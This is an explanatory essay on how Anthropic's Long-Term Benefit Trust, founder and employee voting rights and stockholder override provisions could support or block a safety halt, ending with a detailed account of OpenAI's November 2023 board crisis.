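The trustees can start this process only if they know that something is wrong. The Class T stock entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. loops found that these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares under the pre-listing charter, and supposed that the notice was meant to let the Trust stop such actions through its directors.

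This right is better suited to preventing a sale than to stopping dangerous research. If Anthropic wanted to hand a powerful model to another company, the trustees would hear beforehand and could ask their directors to vote against it. The right doesn't cover a large training run inside the company or an alarming test result, because neither is a transfer. Even for a transfer, notice doesn't give the trustees a veto. They would still need a board majority before the transaction closed, so the length of the notice period matters a great deal.

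The trustees depend more on the board for news about the models themselves. Anthropic has set up a safety and risk committee of directors, and in October KSL named Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. Both owe their seats to the Trust. This is an advantage because they would be the first on the board to hear any bad news that managers brought to the committee.

Trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). This lets them question managers directly. But attending often doesn't mean they have a right to attend, and the company might prefer to meet without them during a serious dispute.

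In all these cases the trustees see what managers choose to show them. An engineer who finds a problem tells a manager, who may tell the chief executive, who may tell the committee, and each of them can decide that the problem is not serious enough to pass on. The trustees could rely less on managers by hiring technical staff whom Anthropic could not dismiss and by giving employees a confidential way to contact the Trust. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust mentions neither measure.

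### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organization; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity group; and Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to work on AI safety. Only Shah, the chair, is still a trustee.

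Three others have joined since. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. The other has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

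The trustees now choose their own successors, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. This arrangement protects them from investors, but a trustee who pressed for an unpopular halt might need colleagues' support within months to stay on. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission, or might raise questions about the trustees' independence.

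Trustees' pay is a smaller worry. Weinberg and Pau found that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but none of it in shares. Cuéllar's move shows another way a trustee could gain a personal interest. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who hope to work for Anthropic later have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a ban on taking such jobs for a few years would remove that reason.

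The trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety is a more serious problem. In its prospectus, Anthropic says the Trust has expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fields well, but none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety research. Christiano, a former trustee, had done so, but he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The Trust's directors do not make up for this, since they come from entertainment, finance and medicine.

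A halt is likely to depend on evidence that specialists dispute. Managers might report that a model behaved well in 98 percent of tests and that new safeguards would catch the remaining failures. To challenge them, a trustee would need to ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested, whether the safeguards had been tested against a determined attacker, and what the researchers had left out. A trustee who did not know to ask these questions could still accept a poor answer, even if they were thoughtful, independent and brave.

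One argument for the present trustees is that the Trust's job is to select and advise directors, not to evaluate models. People who have run large institutions may be better than researchers at judging whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has made decisions under extreme pressure with incomplete information, and when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei pointed to his work on how economies react to disruption. According to Kahn, Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology, so he has experience of assessing technical claims outside his own subject. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah argued that the Trust needed people who understand how AI affects the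 balance of power between nations.

This argument is persuasive for most of the Trust's work. Well-known trustees with careers elsewhere are also harder to intimidate, and journalists and legislators would pay attention if Bernanke resigned in protest. But at the Federal Reserve, Bernanke had hundreds of staff economists who could tell him when a bank's account of its finances looked wrong. In a contested halt, the trustees would have to rely largely on information from the managers they were thinking of overruling. Experience of governing is less useful for recognizing a danger that management has played down than for deciding how to respond to a known one.

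The trustees could answer much of this criticism by giving the vacant fifth seat to an AI safety researcher. With one vote in five, the researcher would still need two other trustees to agree before the Trust could remove anyone.

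## Who can overrule or remake Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees can remove a director who stands in the way of a halt, but other people may be able to replace the trustees or take away their power over the board. Anthropic has always kept a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Before the company listed its shares in November 2026, such a change required a very large majority of the stockholders. Since the listing, it seems to depend mainly on the co-founders and employees.

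### The 2023 failsafe

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement, mentions "failsafe" provisions that let stockholders change the Trust if enough of them agree. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement gave more detail in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They described three ways to make important changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
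- The trustees and the company's directors both consent. This option ended once the trustees could elect most of the directors, presumably because they would then have been making a deal with people they had chosen.
- A supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, whatever the trustees think.

The supermajority vote is the failsafe, and the lawyers wrote that it protects stockholders against the trustees. They also wrote that the required majority would increase over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

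Neither account gave a number. The figures came out in 2024, when the writer of the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published its voting rules in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To amend the Trust's part of the charter, Anthropic needed either separate approval from three groups of stockholders or a very high share of all the general votes:

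| Approval needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock, from the first funding round | Majority | 50% |
| Group by group: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or all general votes counted together | 75% | 85% |

The thresholds rose one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", when the Trust was due to gain full power over the board. The charter set that date at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The blogger put it in November 2024, so the higher figures start in November 2025.

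At least 75% of the directors also had to approve. On the five-seat board of the time, that meant four directors, including at least two from the three seats promised to the Trust. If the same rule applied to today's seven-seat board, it would take six directors, including at least three from the Trust's four seats. This is decent protection, though directors don't have to vote as the trustees wish.

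These figures probably do not describe the failsafe, however. The blogger noticed that they fitted Anthropic's public description badly and suspected that the description referred to the trust agreement, a separate, unpublished document. loops, who studied the charter in force in October 2026, found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the Trust consented and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders approved.

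Under § 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the holders of a class of stock get their own vote on any charter amendment that would make the class's powers worse. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so by default it can veto an amendment that weakens the share. But the charter defines only the share's powers, while the trust agreement determines who controls the share and how they may use it. Stockholders with the power to rewrite the trust agreement could therefore put different people in charge of the share without amending the charter.

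### The rules since the listing

The old formula could not have stayed the same after the listing, because investors' preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company goes public. That conversion would have left two of the three groups in the table with no members.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the co-founders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, Weinberg and Pau reported. On October 22, Bilanz reported that the terms governing the Trust were still undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its proposed charter and the trust agreement with its prospectus.

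Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, read the prospectus in detail. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees together "can overrule" the Trust.

In the narrower of two senses, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees by blocking their choice for the designated seat, which would deny them a board majority. The trustees would keep their positions and their other three directors, and could try again later.

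On the broader reading, founders and employees can change the Trust itself, for instance by replacing the trustees or ending their right to elect directors. They would then have the role that stockholders had under the 2023 failsafe. This would matter far more for a halt, because the trustees could lose control of every board seat they fill, not just one.

The known facts about the employees' shares fit either meaning. In its prospectus, Anthropic limits the Class E vote to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz does not say in his short summary how large a majority of the staff the founders would need. The threshold matters because the founders might win a bare majority after one persuasive speech from Dario Amodei, while a 75% requirement would let a worried minority of researchers protect the Trust.

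Outside investors have certainly lost ground. Under the old rules, 85% of the general vote could in principle have included few or none of the founders' shares. Now no coalition of other stockholders can reach even half of the general vote without the Class F share's 50.1%. If the 85% threshold still applied, the founders would have to find the other 34.9 points among Class A holders, which is about 70% of the votes those holders have. (They would need somewhat less help than that, because the founders own Class A shares too.)

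The founders might also get around the Trust through a merger. Delaware courts have generally allowed a merger to change the rights of a class of stock without a separate vote of that class, unless the charter requires one. The founders could win the stockholder vote by themselves. But the board has to approve the merger first, and the Trust's directors could block it if all four of their seats were filled.

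The blogger found that Anthropic's 2024 charter required it to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the voting power. The trustees could probably remove a director in that time, but they might not find a good replacement.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Popular AI lists its seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of four can decide how to cast the whole 50.1%, so the Amodeis need two of the others to vote with them.

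If no majority of the founders can agree, their votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the investors. Suppose three founders want to replace one of the directors the Trust does not choose, three want to keep that director, and one takes no side. If 60% of the Class A votes favor replacement, then 60% of the founders' votes also count for it, and the motion passes with 60% overall.

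This could matter if the founders voted on whether to weaken the Trust after it had brought about a costly pause. If the usual deadlock rule applied, three founders who supported the trustees could not protect them just by withholding agreement, because the Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, and many Class A holders would want work to resume. The trustees' supporters would need a fourth founder to be sure of defeating the proposal.

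The founders would also have some influence over the Class A result. Lichtenberg reported that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Those donations would gradually reduce their Class A votes, but neither the donations nor selling more stock to the public would dilute the Class F share.

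Anthropic defends this concentration of votes as a protection for its mission, calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Special voting shares are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. It is far less common to combine founders' shares with a trust that elects most of the board.

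The Class F share could help or hinder a halt, depending on what the founders want. It protects them from investors who would like new management if they support a pause, but it also makes them a much stronger opponent for the trustees than scattered stockholders would be if they oppose one. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus suggests that the founders are more likely to oppose a halt if Anthropic would have to stop alone, since he found the company willing to slow frontier work only as part of an industry-wide effort.

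### When the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Five would have to leave, so the departure of both Amodeis would not be enough. The Class T share has no expiry date.

After the lapse, Class A stockholders would control the whole general vote and the three board seats it decides, while the Trust would still fill the other four. When founders lose control, many companies switch to staggered terms, in which only some seats are up for election each year. If one of Anthropic's three seats came up annually, an investor would have to win at three successive annual meetings to fill all three.

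Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. This is plausible because the trustees would no longer face a single bloc that held both the top management jobs and a majority of the general vote. But a new chief executive could still resist them, and investors would be freer to organize against a pause. If the founders' part in any power to override the Trust passed to the Class A holders, the Trust could also have to contend with the investors for whom the original failsafe was written.

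Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If so, it could gain power over the years without becoming more likely to order a halt.

### Large stakes with little vote

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside stockholders, together own more than a quarter of the company but have almost no formal say in running it. Zinner's figures, from the final prospectus, are 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google after the offering, before a small dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Rijo reported that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12%, so the cap presumably uses a different measure from the 14.6%.

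Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which votes only where the law requires it. The clearest case is an amendment that would harm Class N itself, where § 242 would give its holders a class vote. A proposal to dismiss the trustees or transfer their board seats would leave the rights of Class N stock unchanged, so § 242 would not give Amazon and Google a vote on it.

Other suppliers are in the same position. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm bought Class N stock alongside Google in a private sale at the time of the listing. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company's stock.

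Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could therefore create new voters by selling its shares, though it could not use the votes itself. While the Class F share exists, those buyers would only be dividing the same 49.9% among more people. After the founders leave, large sales of this kind could change who elects the three directors outside the Trust's control. (The suppliers' contracts with Anthropic may give them more leverage than their shares do.)

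### Who can sue over the trust agreement

Trustees might break the trust's rules, for instance by using their board seats to help a friend's company. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can complain to a court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so Delaware law allows the trust agreement to name people who can enforce it.

The filed agreement sets a very high bar for outside investors who want to sue. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reported that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

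If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, it has around 17 billion in total. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of them without a vote, which leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. Buying the required tenth of those would have cost roughly $100 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue Anthropic's directors over the public-benefit balance. Investors who bought in the offering cannot meet the one-year condition before November 2027, however much they own.

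The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share each have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The founders can therefore sue without owning a 10% stake. If the trustees replaced directors to get a training pause, the founders might argue that the trustees had ignored their duty to balance profit against the mission. The founders would not necessarily win, since trustees who had weighed both could defend their decision. But they could ask a judge to suspend the new directors' appointments in the meantime, and training might continue while the judge considered the request.

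The company's own right to sue is less of a threat to a Trust whose trustees agree, because the company's board would normally decide whether to sue and the Trust chooses most of that board.

The trustees can use the courts too. The drafting lawyers described an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse on grounds such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. If managers refused to hand over a worrying test result, the trustees could sue. But they would have to know the result existed, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than the training run.

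Almost nobody outside Anthropic can sue trustees who do too little. A university endowment that held $500 million of Anthropic stock and believed the trustees were ignoring their purpose would need about 200 times as much stock to meet the threshold for suing. Sharma notes that such an investor keeps other stockholder remedies but has to rely on someone else to enforce the trust agreement.

### The argument over a "powerless" trust

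The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised doubts about the Trust well before the listing. Anthropic had publicized the failsafe but not the size of the majority it required, and Amazon and Google seemed to own a large part of the company. The blogger feared that a few investors who cared mainly about profit could reach the threshold together. The drafting lawyers had also said that stockholders could "enforce" the Trust, which looked like another possible way to take control of it.

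The Trust's slow start added to the suspicion. Anthropic had planned for the Trust to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not announce that director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

The certificate confirmed that the thresholds existed and were rising. The blogger found no major problem in the document, but admitted to lacking the legal training to spot a well-hidden one. The thresholds excluded non-voting preferred stock, so an investor could own a large share of Anthropic's value that did not count toward them. The blogger still did not know who held the voting shares, and the trust agreement remained secret.

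The worry about enforcement later eased. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the blogger said an independent person had told them that such clauses are normal in Delaware and apply only if the trustees break the rules. The blogger had not checked this, but it agrees with the statute the lawyers cited. In the same comment, the blogger complained that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left. The empty seats in 2026 suggest that this criticism was stronger than the one about enforcement.

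The 2026 filings show that Amazon and Google cannot remove the Trust by vote, alone or together, because their shares carry no general vote. If the decision goes to a general stockholder vote, outside investors cannot remove it without the founders. The enforcement clause is far too demanding for an activist investor to use casually. It is also wrong to call the Trust "powerless," because it has now elected a majority of a full board, if only for a few weeks.

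Critics in 2024 feared that investors could override the trustees. According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees now hold that power instead. Some of those founders run the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

### Whether there should be a failsafe

It is easy to justify having some way to remove bad trustees. The trustees choose one another, so no outside voter can dismiss them, and three of the current four could in principle fill the Trust's board seats with allies. A lawsuit would help if they broke the trust agreement, but if they followed every rule and still showed terrible judgment, only some power to override them would help.

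The design is also new, and the lawyers who drafted it called the Trust a "modest experiment". It would be strange to put an experiment that nobody can end in charge of a very valuable company. Investors might have refused to fund Anthropic without some protection. Even people who care only about safety should want a remedy if the trustees became careless or were bribed or threatened.

A vote to override the Trust works just as well against good trustees who have done something unpopular as against bad ones. A halt is the decision most likely to unite founders, employees and stockholders against the trustees, because all three groups would lose money. The trustees would probably be least popular when a danger was serious enough to justify a long pause but too technical or too secret to explain. They might also ask for less than they thought necessary, knowing that a stronger demand could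 lead to their removal.

The longer a halt lasts, the more vulnerable it is to an override. A two-week release delay would probably end before anyone could organize a staff vote, but a six-month training pause would leave plenty of time for one. An open-ended stop would be the most vulnerable, because the founders could keep asking employees to vote for an override as losses grew and memory of the original warning faded.

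Giving employees a part in the decision may still be better than leaving it to investors. Employees might refuse to help the founders dismiss trustees who had acted on good evidence, though they would have to refuse the people they work for.

Anthropic could reduce the risk without abolishing the failsafe. It could let an override replace the trustees but keep any halt in place until the new trustees had reviewed the evidence, or it could delay any change to the Trust by several months. Sharma recommends that whoever overrides a pause be named and give their reasons in writing before a release. Applying the same rule to overrides of the Trust would at least force the founders and employees to explain what the trustees had got wrong.

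## OpenAI's board in November 2023

Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to outvote its trustees, but in November 2023 nobody could outvote the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which fully controlled the company. The directors fired chief executive Sam Altman on a Friday and had agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday night.

### The structure before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary because it needed far more money, mostly for computers, than donors were giving. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only a limited return, which is why people called it a "capped-profit" company. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake. Any profit beyond an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit.

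The nonprofit's board governed the whole organization. It answered to no stockholders, and its directors chose their own successors. OpenAI warned investors in writing that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that they could lose everything, and that they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), but it had no seat on the board.

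In early November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The three independent directors, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it.

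Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025, part of which a reader posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three other directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, which gave him the opportunity.

The same majority could have ordered a release delay, a training pause or an open-ended stop. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the directors would not have had to replace anyone first.

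### From Friday to Tuesday

Much of the detail about those days comes from the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission. According to trial exhibits reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on Thursday, November 16 that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

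The directors announced the decision on Friday in a statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay as president, but he quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen report that, according to Brockman, Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance.

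Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning either. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he thought a director should have called him first, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner".

By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. Microsoft was also preparing in case they did not return. Within 24 hours of the firing, according to The American Bazaar, it had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire the two men and much of OpenAI's staff.

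The directors spent part of the weekend looking for someone else to run the company. They approached four executives, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The approach to Amodei included the idea of merging the two companies. Sutskever testified that he joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, that Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute.

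On Sunday the board told staff that it stood by its decision, because Altman's lack of openness had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". It then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad".

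On Monday, Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. OpenAI's employees then published a letter to the board. They threatened to resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men, appointed two new lead independent directors and stepped down themselves. They wrote, "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees."

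By 5:10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, 738 of about 770 employees had signed the letter, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a WIRED article. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747, or 97% of the staff, by the end of the day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press saw a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

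The employees had a large sum at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and that the firing had put it in doubt.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would get a board seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Plans for the share sale soon resumed, and investors were expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

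The departing directors won some concessions. Altman had to give up his board seat, one director who had voted to dismiss him remained, and the new board commissioned an outside review. But Altman regained his seat less than four months later. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

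### Whether the firing was about safety

The directors did not stop any training run or hold back any product, although people often describe the episode as a cautious board's attempt to stop dangerous research. In their announcement, they praised Murati as the leader of OpenAI's "research, product, and safety functions" and said they expected a seamless transition. Shear wrote on X that he had checked the reasons for Altman's removal before taking the job, and that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety.

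An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale came to the same conclusion after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

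The review should be read with some care because a committee of the new board commissioned it and OpenAI released only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who is close to Musk, testified that she was troubled by how little the public had learned from it. But Toner, who had reason to dispute a review that cleared Altman to stay, had already given the same basic explanation. She attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to AI safety, in Robison's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

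Testimony in 2026 showed that some of the distrust concerned safety procedures. According to Futurism, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Sutskever included the incident, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, in a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

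The directors also believed that they heard about important events too late. Toner said in a 2024 interview that they learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial she added that this had not surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, said that all the directors voiced "extreme concern" about not being told. McCauley said that by late 2023 they doubted they could trust what Altman was telling them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

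Altman rejects this picture. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026) and described himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati, whose evidence did him the most damage, called her own concerns "completely management related". The trial did not settle who was right, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit and not the merits of the firing. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*).

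Some of the directors may still have had a larger danger in mind. During the weekend, Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This is weak evidence of what the four directors thought, because Murati was paraphrasing them in the middle of a crisis, but it broadly fits the reasons they gave publicly. Directors who expect to oversee a very powerful technology, and who think the chief executive misleads them, can reasonably want to replace him before any particular model becomes dangerous.

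So the directors were trying to fix how the board got the information it would need to decide on a safety halt. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, thought this was proper. He said that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and misled colleagues about it, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

### Staff money and loyalty

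One common explanation for the reversal is that employees wanted the money from selling their stock. If investors had bought $1 billion of stock in equal amounts from all 770 employees, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts would have varied enormously, and other shareholders could sell too, but the sale gave many people a reason to want the crisis over quickly.

Money cannot be the whole explanation, because carrying out the threat would probably have wrecked the sale. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the employees' pay, but a Microsoft salary would not have restored the value of their shares in a company they had left empty of staff. The threat made financial sense only if the signers expected the board to give in or thought their shares were nearly worthless without Altman.

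Personal loyalty to Altman also mattered, and he and Brockman worked to strengthen it. McCauley testified that directors heard the two men were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Yet Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, signed the letter too. Murati had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management more than a year earlier. She later testified that she wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

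Sutskever's finances make his motives harder to judge. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he had not worried about losing it that weekend, and his vote to fire Altman supports that claim. Fear that OpenAI would collapse could unite employees who admired Altman, those who distrusted him, and those who mainly wanted to sell their shares.

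### Dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with both money and the computers on which it trained its models. Sutskever testified, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Microsoft could have threatened to cut OpenAI off. Press accounts of the trial describe no such threat, and Microsoft may not have needed one, because its offer of jobs was enough.

The offer made the staff's threat believable because 747 people could move together within days and keep working with the same colleagues. Otherwise they would have had to find work separately, and many would have lost interest in leaving once the anger faded. Nadella said "we wanted to hang on to the band," and testified that he was trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk.

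It also weakened the directors' argument for holding out. At a meeting after the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, because a charity for the benefit of humanity does not always have to preserve its own company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, though he did not think these were extreme enough. But if OpenAI had been destroyed, most of its researchers would have resumed their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them.

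Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI. OpenAI's collapse would have hurt Microsoft, though less than it would have hurt anyone else. Nadella said in a podcast during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial he said he had meant the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its position in the AI being developed. Zilis took the remark to mean complete control and called it "terrifying".

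Messages from the following days show that Nadella had some influence over the choice of new directors. He objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella pointed out that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Still, it is unusual to ask an investor who has no right to appoint directors.

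### The missing explanation

The directors never told employees what Altman had done. Nadella asked board members and could not get a clear answer. Even Shear, whom they had just hired, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary summary of the crisis.

The board had evidence against Altman, but had collected it in a way that made it hard to use. Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The memo named other people who could confirm or correct its claims, but Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to them. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the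 safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

As a result, the board needed Murati to vouch for its decision, and she would not. By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and she was waiting to see how things would turn out without realizing that its legitimacy depended largely on her. By Murati's account, the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. The two accounts can both be right. The directors had relied on a single executive without first making sure that she would support them in public.

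WilmerHale also criticized the process, finding that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever blamed inexperience in "board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, which may have been the most damaging misjudgment of the affair.

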